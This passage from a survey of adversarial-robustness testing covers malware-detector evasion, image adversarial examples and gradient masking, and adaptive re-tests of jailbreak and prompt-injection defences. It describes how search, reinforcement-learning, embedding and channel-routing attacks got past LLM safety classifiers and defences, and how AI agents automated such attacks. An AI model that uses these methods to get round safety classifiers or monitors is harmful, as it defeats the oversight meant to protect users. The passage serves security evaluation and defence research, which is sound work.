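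Researchers at the security company McAfee ran a larger experiment on Windows programs. The detector in Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019), *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, was a neural network that used 491 features recording a program's calls to the operating system. Without an attack, it flagged 88.3% of the malware in one test set. The researchers varied what the attacker knew:

- A white-box attacker who added 12 features to each file reduced the detection rate to 9.9%.
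- An attacker who knew the features but not the network trained a substitute and attacked that instead. Adding two features reduced the real detector's rate to 14.7%.
- An attacker who knew which calls mattered, but not how the detector turned them into numbers, only reduced the rate to about 70%.

Most of these attacks altered lists of features rather than programs. In one live test, however, a security researcher added copies of one harmless call to a malicious program's source code. The detector's confidence that the program was malware fell from 98.43% to zero once the code contained eight copies.

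Huang and colleagues then tested defences. Adversarial training raised the detection rate for attacked files from 30.4% to 93.1% and also reduced false alarms. A method that compresses the features detected 91.3% of attacked files but flagged about a third of clean files. These are good results against stored attacks. The researchers had generated the attacked files with their substitute network before they retrained the detector, and they report no new attack on the retrained version. Attacks built for the old detector are a fixed test of the retrained one, so the 93.1% is an estimate of F_fixed. Huang and colleagues call defence against a powerful adaptive attack an open challenge.

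Other detectors don't use hand-picked features. MalConv, a neural network from 2017, reads the raw bytes of a Windows program, so engineers don't have to decide what matters. But this also gives attackers more to change, because a program file can contain bytes that never run. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) used white-box access to choose bytes to add to the end of each file, and usually evaded the network by changing less than 1% of the bytes. Li describes an attack of the same kind, COPYCAT, on detectors that convert a program's bytes into an image. It caused misclassification rates of 98.9% for Windows programs and 96.5% for software from internet-connected devices, and all the altered programs could still run.

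The history of one hardened Android detector shows how such a defence can fail without being useless. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, kept Drebin's weighted sum but limited the size of the weights, so that no feature could count for very much. If w_max is the largest weight allowed, changing one yes-or-no feature moves the score s by at most w_max. To bring a flagged app below the threshold τ, an attacker therefore has to change at least

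(s − τ) / w_max

features. The limit forces the attacker to make more changes, but it doesn't stop an attacker for whom changes are cheap. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, transplanted pieces of benign apps into malicious ones. Each piece brought many features with it, and the resulting apps evaded both Drebin and the hardened version. The attacker had white-box access, and the attack produced actual apps that satisfied explicit conditions on realism, which altered lists of features don't have to meet.

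### Defences that did better

The font count was a weak feature for PDFrate because malware doesn't depend on it. Other features are harder for an attacker to remove. A malicious PDF that works by running a script, for example, needs an object that starts the script. Tong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, identified such features by removing objects from malicious PDFs and checking in a sandbox whether the files still did harm. They then trained detectors against simulated attacks that had to keep these conserved features unchanged. The resulting detectors were much more robust when the researchers tested them with the automated search from Xu and colleagues.

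This defence uses knowledge about malware that the detector couldn't have learned from labelled files alone, and it depends on that knowledge staying correct. A feature is conserved only relative to the exploits the researchers examined, and a new exploit might not need it. Benign documents can also contain scripts, so conserved features alone don't separate malicious files from harmless ones.

Other researchers have tried to prove that a detector will resist a whole set of changes. Failed attacks can't give an upper bound on F_worst, but a proof sometimes can. Suppose that B(x) is a precisely defined set of changed versions of x, and that for a share v of the malicious files in a test, somebody proves that the detector flags every version in B(x). An attacker restricted to B(x) can then succeed on at most 1 − v of those files. If B(x) also contains everything that the real attacker could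 send, then

F_worst ≤ 1 − v.

If A(x) extends beyond B(x), the attacker may find a way through outside the part that the proof covers.

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) produced guarantees of this kind for insertions and deletions in a limited number of branches of the PDF's tree. They trained a neural network so that a verification program could confirm the property for most of their test files. Attackers who ignored the limits could still evade the network, but they generally had to make many more changes than against other detectors. As with the weight limit on Drebin, how much harder this made evasion depends on how hard each change is. Such guarantees also don't extend to attacks outside the proof. Wagner and Soto's 2002 proof covered every padded version of one attack, but a slightly different attack got through.

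*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) pursues the same aim for Windows programs. The researchers add random noise to the detector's inputs and also test it on working programs that a tool called PyMetaEngine has rewritten. They repeat the procedure with MalConv to see whether the approach works on a different kind of detector. Testing with rewritten programs is a useful check on a mathematical guarantee, since an attacker rewrites code and doesn't add random noise to a list of numbers. But the tool rewrites the programs before the detector scores them. The test would be harder if the tool could use the scores to keep rewriting a program until it got past the detector.

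Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, trained detectors against such a responsive attacker. They treat the contest as two nested optimization problems, much like the defender-first games of Brückner and Scheffer. The attacker is a program that learns from experience which changes to a Windows file help it evade detection. It evaded ordinary detectors, and detectors with basic adversarial retraining, at rates as high as 90%. With the nested method, the rate fell to between 0% and 1.89%.

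That is among the strongest results for any malware defence tested against an adaptive attacker, and it supports the view that one round of retraining is too little. But it covers only three malware families and one attack framework. PDFrate's own defence worked only against the attack it anticipated, which is a reason to wait for tests with other attacks before concluding that this detector resists evasion in general.

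Comparisons between defences also depend on which files the attacker starts from. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares five variants of a defence for detectors that adapt as malware changes over time. It defines the attack success rate as the share of flagged malware that the attacker can get past the detector, so files the detector would have missed anyway don't count as successes. But if each detector is tested only on the files it flags, the rates aren't comparable.

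Suppose detector P flags 90 of 100 malicious files and the attacker gets 45 of those through, while detector Q flags only the 50 most blatant files and the attacker gets 20 of those through. P still catches 45 files after the attack and Q catches only 30, yet Q looks more robust because the attack success rate is 40% against Q and 50% against P. The researchers fix this by attacking only the files that every detector in the comparison flags at the same false-positive rate. If P also flags all of Q's 50 files, and the attacker gets 15 of them past P, the rates become 30% for P and 40% for Q.

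The drawback of this remedy is that it drops the files that only some of the detectors catch, so a weak detector can shrink the common set to a few obvious cases. Hidost, for example, reduced the set from 1,384 working PDFs to about 500. For this reason, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* also compares the defences by their true-positive rates on unaltered malware and by how much computing they need.

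### From possible to common

All these experiments assume that an attacker is present and willing to make the effort. The search by Xu and colleagues succeeded on all 500 files, which shows that an attacker who sees the scores and can submit files freely to an unchanging detector can evade it in an estimated 16 minutes per file. The experiment doesn't measure how many malware authors would make that effort, and many may have no reason to if their victims run an outdated detector or none at all.

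The studies do contain some evidence of what real attackers were doing. Xu and colleagues found that some PDFs in the public archive were deliberately malformed, in ways that could confuse the software that detectors use to read them. After repair, 19 of the files turned out to be duplicates of others. The attack script that Wagner and Soto picked more or less at random included steps to escape a common confinement measure, whether or not the target used it, and the same code appeared in many other scripts. Wagner and Soto concluded that once a weak protection becomes widespread, attackers build a countermeasure into all their attacks. Fogla and colleagues mention toolkits that let novices disguise their attacks.

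These traces show that some attackers adapted, and that one person's countermeasure can spread to people who couldn't have devised it. But they come from files and scripts that researchers happened to examine, so they can't show how often attackers adapt. Later demonstrations against commercial products can't show this either. Researchers carried out the 2019 bypass of the antivirus Cylance, for example.

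## How re-testing image-recognition defences produced a method

Researchers worked out most of the method for testing against adaptive attackers by studying image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "truck" or "cat". They chose these programs for practical reasons, and few believed that misread photographs were the most serious security problem.

One reason is that the set of allowed changes, A(x), is easy to define for images. Instead of running an altered file or judging a chatbot's answer, researchers could simply limit how far each number in the picture may move. If the numbers in a picture run from 0 to 1, an altered picture x′ belongs to A(x) when

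|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the picture.

A common choice of ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, a change that is hard to see. The correct label stays the same, so the attack succeeds if the classifier gives any other label. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

The other reason is that gradients make the search cheap. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker who tried changing them one at a time would need thousands of queries just to learn which way to move each one. With white-box access, one calculation gives the gradient g of the classifier's error, which covers all 3,072 numbers at once. The standard attack repeats one step many times:

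x_new = clip(x_old + α · sign(g)),

where α is the size of the step and "clip" brings any number that has moved too far back within ε of its original value. A program's bytes and a message's words don't allow this directly, because nobody can send a slightly altered word in the way that they can send a slightly brighter pixel.

Gilmer and colleagues objected that hardly any real attacker is limited to tiny changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, their guidelines for testers, but argue that a defence that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That is a good reason to run the test, but not to trust a defence that passes it.

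### Ten detectors of altered images

By 2017, attempts to build classifiers that labelled altered images correctly had mostly failed, and several groups tried to detect and reject the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They simulated one attacker who didn't know the detector existed, one with white-box access, and one who knew how the developers had trained the detector but didn't know its weights.

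Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One read the classifier's internal layers, much as a probe reads a chatbot's activations. It caught 99% of the images produced by two simple attacks. Against a stronger general-purpose attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of unaltered images.

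With white-box access, they evaded all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The attacks worked by giving the search a goal that included the detector. For one detector, the search minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ(x′) + ℓ_det(x′)],

where the first term measures the size of the change, ℓ penalizes an image that the classifier doesn't yet mislabel as the attacker wants, ℓ_det penalizes an image that looks suspicious to the detector, and c sets the balance. Without ℓ_det, the search has no reason to avoid whatever the detector looks for.

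Another detector relied on a quirk of its test data, much as PDFrate relied on the number of fonts. It had done well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The detector picked up changes that ordinary attacks made to those pixels. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and on colour photographs Carlini and Wagner found no difference to detect.

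The detector that held up best ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the runs disagreed. The first white-box attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their objective, whose parts varied on such different scales that the search couldn't balance them. After they rewrote the objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs it needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still couldn't see them. If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they would have mistaken a fault in their attack for resistance in the detector.

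### Hidden gradients

A defence can also make an attack fail by depriving it of a useful gradient, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a picture has only one number, its brightness x, and the classifier computes the score

s(x) = 10 · (0.56 − x),

and answers "cat" if the score is above zero. The picture has x = 0.50 and the attacker may change x by up to 0.10. The gradient is −10 everywhere, so the attacker knows to increase the brightness, and at x = 0.57 the classifier no longer answers "cat".

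Now the developer adds a "defence" that rounds the score to two decimal places.

| Brightness | Original score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| 0.5001 | 0.599 | 0.60 |
| 0.5100 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.5700 | −0.100 | −0.10 |

The rounded score is flat around x = 0.50, so its gradient there is zero. An attack that follows the gradient never moves, and the developer reports that it failed. But the classifier still gets the picture wrong at x = 0.57, so the true failure rate, F_worst, hasn't improved. A black-box attacker who compares the scores at 0.50 and 0.51 can estimate the slope as −0.10/0.01 = −10 and succeed.

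In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They had therefore not picked easy targets. They found masked gradients in seven of the nine, and broke six of those completely and one partly within the threat model each paper had stated.

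Some of these defences included a step that isn't smooth, such as rounding, so the researchers ran the real defence to get the score but used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. Other defences made random changes to the picture or the network, which made the gradient from any single run misleading, so the researchers averaged it over many runs. The developers of one random defence had reported 32.8% accuracy and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the accuracy to zero.

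Thermometer encoding's developers could have noticed the problem in their own results. Their defence replaces each number in an image with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their white-box attack. They also reported only 67% accuracy in a black-box test, which used images built to fool a different model. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the white-box attack must have been weaker than it should have been. When Athalye and colleagues replaced that attack with one that used a smooth approximation, accuracy fell to 30%.

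### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Developers responded to these results by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Most had withstood their developers' own adaptive attacks, but all thirteen proved much weaker than claimed, and most added no robustness.

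The re-test needed no new techniques, and its attacks were simpler than the developers' own. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own.

One of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to a picture and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted, since altered pictures tend to be more sensitive to noise. Its developers had tried attacking it with noise-resistant pictures, with little success. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the classifier was unusually confident about those pictures, which still made them stand out. They searched instead for pictures whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. The detection rate fell from the claimed 71.4% to 17%, and to zero once the attack also allowed for the noise.

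Another defence combined three neural networks with a lot of randomness. The randomness made it mislabel unaltered pictures 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result isn't an estimate of how many published defences fail. But they kept every defence they initially selected, and all had passed peer review. A developer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it is robust, even if they meant the attack to be adaptive. Nasr and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion after re-testing twelve language-model defences.

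### The procedure

The 2019 guidelines give advice based on this experience. The rough procedure below combines that advice with some additions from the re-tests.

1. State the threat model precisely enough that an experiment could refute the claim. "90% accuracy if no number changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has white-box access" meets this standard. The tester must then stay within those limits. A developer may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture qualify, but a fixed secret number added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.
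2. Find out what the defence relies on. This usually means reading the code, asking why existing attacks might fail, and removing components to see which ones matter. If the defence uses randomness, the tester should fix the random numbers and attack again. An attack that still fails is probably faulty.
3. Build an objective that covers the whole defence, including any detector or preprocessing step, and check that a better score on the objective really brings the attack closer to success.
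4. Increase the budget until success stops rising. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack does any better. White-box attacks on small photographs generally need no more than 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries.
5. Try attacks of different kinds, including some that don't use gradients, and look for results that should be impossible.
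6. Combine the results picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools pictures 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools pictures 31 to 70. Each leaves the classifier with 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves it with 30%.

The impossible results in step 5 are the most useful warning signs, because the tester can spot them without understanding the defence. A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, since the white-box attacker could have used it too. For similar reasons, one large step shouldn't beat many small ones, random guessing shouldn't find altered pictures that a gradient search missed, and allowing larger changes shouldn't reduce the success rate. If there is no limit on the changes, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could turn every picture into the same plain grey. Results that break these rules are all forms of the hardness inversion that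 Gilmer and colleagues described. They show that an attack is faulty, but an attack can be weak without producing any of them.

Testers following the guidelines also report accuracy on unaltered pictures and, for detectors, the false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues warn testers not to treat a completed checklist as proof that a defence works, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. Following the checklist also takes a lot of work. In the 2018 re-test, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues counted only about one re-testing paper for every ten that proposed defences.

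### The defence that survived

Adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), was the main defence to survive the 2018 re-test. It works better on images than on malware because the many-step gradient attack comes reasonably close to finding the largest error in A(x). Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, where an ordinary classifier scores about zero. They could not show that the developers had overstated the defence's robustness. A second defence survived, but it was a variant of adversarial training with weaker claims.

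Even at 47% accuracy, an attacker can fool the classifier on more than half of the pictures. Madry and colleagues' hardened network also got only about 87% of unaltered photographs right, compared with about 95% for the same network after ordinary training. Hardening takes much longer than ordinary training because the program has to attack every picture before learning from it. If the attack takes seven steps, the computation grows roughly eightfold. In 2018, researchers still found it hard to apply the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The method also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, as it did for Podschwadt and Takabi's Android detector.

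Several developers tried to improve adversarial training by combining it with another technique, and made it worse. Adding thermometer encoding reduced accuracy under attack from about 50% to 30%. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 replaced part of the network with a function that deliberately ruined the gradient, and its developers claimed 50% accuracy when it was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient by averaging over 20,000 random points near each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training also uses gradients to create the attacks it trains the model on, so a defence that hides gradients weakens those attacks, and the model learns to resist only weak ones.

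### A standard suite of attacks

Few developers have the time or inclination to devise a strong attack on their own work. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offered a ready-made alternative, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks: two versions of the many-step gradient attack with different objectives, one that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that uses only the model's scores and no gradients. The settings are the same for every model, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. AutoAttack counts a picture as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because some models defeat one or more of the attacks almost completely, but in Croce and Hein's experiments at least one attack always worked well.

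AutoAttack became the standard tool for RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a paper on a new image defence, still describes it that way. It falls between fixed and adaptive attacks. It calculates new pictures for each model, so it is much stronger than a stored collection, but its procedure stays the same whatever the defence does. It would probably still work against the rounded score in the example above, because one of its attacks doesn't need gradients. However, its objectives contain no term for a separate detector, so a tester would have to add that term.

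A defence that fails AutoAttack is therefore weak, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack built for it. For this reason, RobustBench lists both each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. By 2022 the ranking covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which describes a program that automatically assembles suites of attacks like AutoAttack.

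### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own analysis. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *AutoAdvExBench* with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. They collected 51 working implementations of real image defences, and 24 from an online course, for which published defences were rewritten to be easy to study. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures within the usual limits. It counted as breaking the defence if it cut accuracy to less than half the level on unaltered pictures.

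An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercise-style defences but only 13% of the real ones. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% and 21%. The researchers divided the task into four stages. Of the 51 real defences, the agent with the newer model got 31 running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and completed a many-step attack on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient to attack with. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library. When the gradient was misleading, the agent never found a way around it, although Athalye and colleagues had published remedies seven years earlier.

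The scores rose quickly. In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Those models are several generations old, so the figures probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. Attacks on some of the defences had been published, so the models might have seen them in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper made little difference.

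More recent work has moved on to language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with white-box access and a library of 33 earlier attack methods wrote new ones, mostly by recombining known ideas. The new attacks succeeded on up to 80% of 40 unseen harmful requests against an openly available safeguard model, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. *Claudini* argues that every defence should face at least this kind of automated search. Its results are evidence against the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, at least where the agent can measure its progress with a single number. But the agents did much worse without the library, so they still depended on attacks that people had invented.

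Automated attacks can also be weak, as two October 2026 papers on protecting AI agents from prompt injection illustrate. *APEX* tried an automated attack tool on one combination of benchmark and model and found that it did little better than the benchmark's original attacks. It left the result out of its adaptive tests because the tool put so little pressure on the defence. *RATION* describes two attacks in which a language model kept revising the injected text, and a third, handwritten attack that took the defence into account but stayed fixed. The handwritten attack succeeded less often than the benchmark's ordinary one, which is a warning sign under the 2019 guidelines. *RATION* optimized the two automated attacks against its own defence only, and acknowledges that this may make the competing defences look stronger than they are.

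## Re-testing jailbreak defences with adaptive attacks

Few developers of jailbreak defences build a new attack to test their own work. Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that developers mostly replayed stored prompts that had worked on older models, or ran a general attack program with little computing power. They thought research on language models was worse in this respect than research on image classifiers had been a decade earlier.

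### Stored prompts and general attack programs

Much of this testing draws on two collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. HarmBench contains harmful requests, on subjects from phishing to weapons, and supplies a model to judge the answers. JailbreakBench also includes benign requests, so testers can check whether a defence refuses too much, and it has a common format for publishing successful jailbreaks. A test that uses these collections can still be adaptive if the tester takes a request from HarmBench and devises an attack on the particular defence. If the tester instead sends the request inside an already published jailbreak, the result only estimates F_fixed, the failure rate on stored attacks.

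An adaptive attack also becomes a fixed one when somebody records it and replays it against another model. *Anthropic Red Team*, by the Stanford research group AIMS, explains that Stanford's HELM Safety ranking does this with prompts from conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's models. The original attackers could read each reply and change course, but the ranking gives every model the same prompts however it answers. AIMS lists the test as saturated, so it now does little to distinguish the better models from each other.

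The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a broader ranking, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five tests. Four are public, and the new one checks whether a model's refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests. The firm tests proprietary models through the companies' own services and runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker could. Buyers can compare dozens of models on the same requests, but a good score doesn't show how a model would fare against an attacker who had studied it. The firm calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated techniques.

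General attack programs write new prompts for each model and use its replies to improve them. Like AutoAttack for images, they fall between fixed and adaptive attacks, but they are much less dependable. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) lists earlier results for one small model, Llama-2-Chat-7B. Four automated methods had succeeded on 4%, 10%, 54% and 92% of the harmful requests, so the result of a test could depend on which program the developer chose. The programs can also need many queries. According to Nasr and colleagues, one widely used program takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens.

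Some developers do attack their own defences. *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak detector, reports a random search for text that would make the detector let harmful requests through. The search never succeeded. The detector may be strong, or the search may have had no useful signal to guide it, as with the rounded score in the image example.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) contains a clearer warning sign. Its defence compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks before it runs further checks. The developers used a language model to reword 1,440 jailbreaks, over as many as 20 rounds, so that they looked less familiar, which targeted only the comparison step. Of the reworded prompts, 1.4% worked, compared with 4.9% of the originals. The developers suggest that the rewording weakened whatever had made the prompts effective. An attacker who knew the defence could have sent the originals,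 so the rate for an adaptive attacker must be at least 4.9%.

### Attacks fitted to one model

Andriushchenko and colleagues first posted their own results in 2024. They adjusted their attack to each model, but not to each request, and tried it on 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on all 50 for every leading model they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The earlier success rates they list were often far lower, such as 30% for Llama-2-Chat-13B and 16% for Claude 3 Haiku, but those two figures come from tests that used different requests.

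These rates are per request, and a single request could take up to 10,000 steps with as many as ten restarts. The researchers had full access to the Llama models and used numerical scores from OpenAI's models, but they saw only text from the Claude models. For Claude, they mostly relied on a feature of Anthropic's interface. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top mark, but about 20% of those verdicts were wrong for Claude 2.1.

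A tester could easily have stopped too soon. On the small Llama 2 model, the simplest version of the attack never worked, a stronger version succeeded on about half of the requests, and the full version succeeded on all of them. The new attack also succeeded on every request to R2D2, a model that had been adversarially trained against a well-known attack program. As with the malware detectors, training against one kind of attack had not protected the model from another.

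Circuit Breakers, a defence re-tested later in 2024, trains a model so that the internal activity behind a harmful answer breaks down before the answer appears. Its developers tested it more thoroughly than most, trying several white-box attacks and checking the judge's decisions by hand (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024). One attack changed the embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of the input inside the model. It succeeded only 15.7% of the time on one protected model and 9.6% on another.

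Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these rates were suspiciously low because the attack could change the embeddings without limit, and on images an attack without limits should always succeed. They changed how the search updated the embeddings and where it started, without any tuning, and the rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they then checked 20 answers for each request over the course of the attack, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, the rate reached 100% on both models.

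Part of that last increase probably comes from having more tries. A lenient judge doesn't seem to explain it, since a manual check of 20 successes and 20 failures found one false success and three missed successes. The more serious limit is that the attacker must be able to change embeddings, which users of proprietary models can't do. Schwinn and Geisler call this attacker unrealistically strong for those models and consider the attack mainly relevant to models with published weights.

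### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, a team of 14 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, then carried out the broadest re-test so far. It covered twelve defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team posted the paper in October 2025, and it appeared at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026.

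| Kind of defence | Success rates of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Prompting: extra text emphasizes the user's task or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training: the model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering: a separate detector screens the input or output | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
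| Secret knowledge: a hidden check looks for signs that an input has redirected the model | Data Sentinel, every case; MELON, 95% |

The team considered three levels of access, from white-box to text-only, and used four families of attack. They tried the gradient-based attack only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes attacks, receives scores and improves through further training. The model had 32 sessions of five tries for each case. Search-based attacks keep a pool of promising attempts and use a language model to vary them, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth family was human red-teaming, through an online contest with over 500 participants. For each defence, the team chose the methods that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

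Adaptive attacks often had much higher success rates than fixed ones. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while hidden instructions try to redirect it. The search attack raised this to 96%. Full knowledge of how a defence worked also helped, raising the search attack's success rate against MELON on one model from 76% with no information to 95%.

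The AgentDojo results also include undefended models, which makes it easier to see what each defence contributed. The table shows success rates (%) for the benchmark's stored attack and the adaptive search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
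| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the stored attack failed every time, even with no defence. A developer who used it to test a new defence on that model would have measured a 0% success rate and learned nothing about the defence. The search attack revealed differences that the stored attack missed, including some that favour the defences. PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points on all four models tested. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it also raised the median number of queries before a success from 13 to 46. But the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39%, so PIGuard may have achieved much of this protection by blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would remain as robust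 at an acceptable false-positive rate.

The twelve results don't show that every defence fails. The team left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material, because the team's attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen cases. These designs suit only some tasks. They also require the user's instructions to be trustworthy, so they offer little protection against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

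### From prompt-injection detectors to harm classifiers

The team tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, using requests from HarmBench, and neither is a harm classifier. The four detectors are separate classifiers, but the team tested them on prompt injection, which is a different detection problem. An injected instruction to send an email can look like ordinary office text, and a detector that sees only the document has no way to check whether the user wanted the email sent. By contrast, a request for help with a weapon is harmful whoever makes it, and an output classifier can also examine the answer.

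The automated attacker also saw each detector's verdict and confidence score, neither of which a company hosting a chatbot has to show users. It is unclear how much this information helped. A search that used only verdicts evaded the PDF detectors described earlier, and contest participants got past Protect AI and PromptGuard without knowing that a detector might be there. But the participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, which a hosted service may not reveal.

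Nobody closed the attackers' accounts during these tests, either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful attacks on Model Armor took at least 22 queries. Banning users after ten suspicious messages might have stopped many of these attacks, if the failed attempts looked suspicious. Model Armor is a commercial Google product, so the weakness isn't confined to research prototypes. Together, these results are a strong reason to test hosted harm classifiers with adaptive attacks, but they don't justify predicting a 90% success rate against them.

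*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fills part of the gap with tests run in July 2026 on harm classifiers and whole models. The tests used harmful requests from HarmBench and a black-box attack that adapts after each failure. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against YuFeng-XGuard, a harm classifier, and over 90% of the time against the hosted model GPT-5.5. Success against the classifier meant getting it to label a disguised harmful prompt as safe. The attack did not also have to get a useful answer from a chatbot, so its success rate against a complete system could be lower. HarmBench also covers a wide range of misuse, whereas some developers aim their hosted classifiers at one dangerous subject and accept many false alarms, as Anthropic did for biology when it launched Fable 5.

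The same attack succeeded more than 92% of the time against models from two earlier projects that had trained an attacker and a defender together. This supports the caution about the malware detectors that Jurečková and colleagues trained in a similar way, since a defence can learn to resist the attacker it trained with and still fail against a different one. The classifier that Qi and colleagues trained against their own attack flagged an average of 95.0% of harmful inputs across nine benchmarks, but it too needs testing by an attacker from outside the project.

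If both a model and a classifier can refuse a request, testers also need to know which of them did. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, distinguished the two by the fixed sentence that the classifier returns in place of the model's answer when it blocks a request. Testers can therefore count the classifier's blocks exactly. In one experiment with 100 disguised harmful requests per condition, the classifier blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the classifier produced 41–45% of the refusals.

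When the software instead gave the classifier the plain request behind the disguise, the classifier blocked 98. No real defender has the plain request, but Zhang and colleagues found that several published testing programs could supply it by accident. When the request travelled through a channel that the classifier didn't read, the classifier blocked none, and all the refusals came from the model. Ptacek and Newsham had exploited the same kind of gap in intrusion monitors.

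### A defence broken and rebuilt

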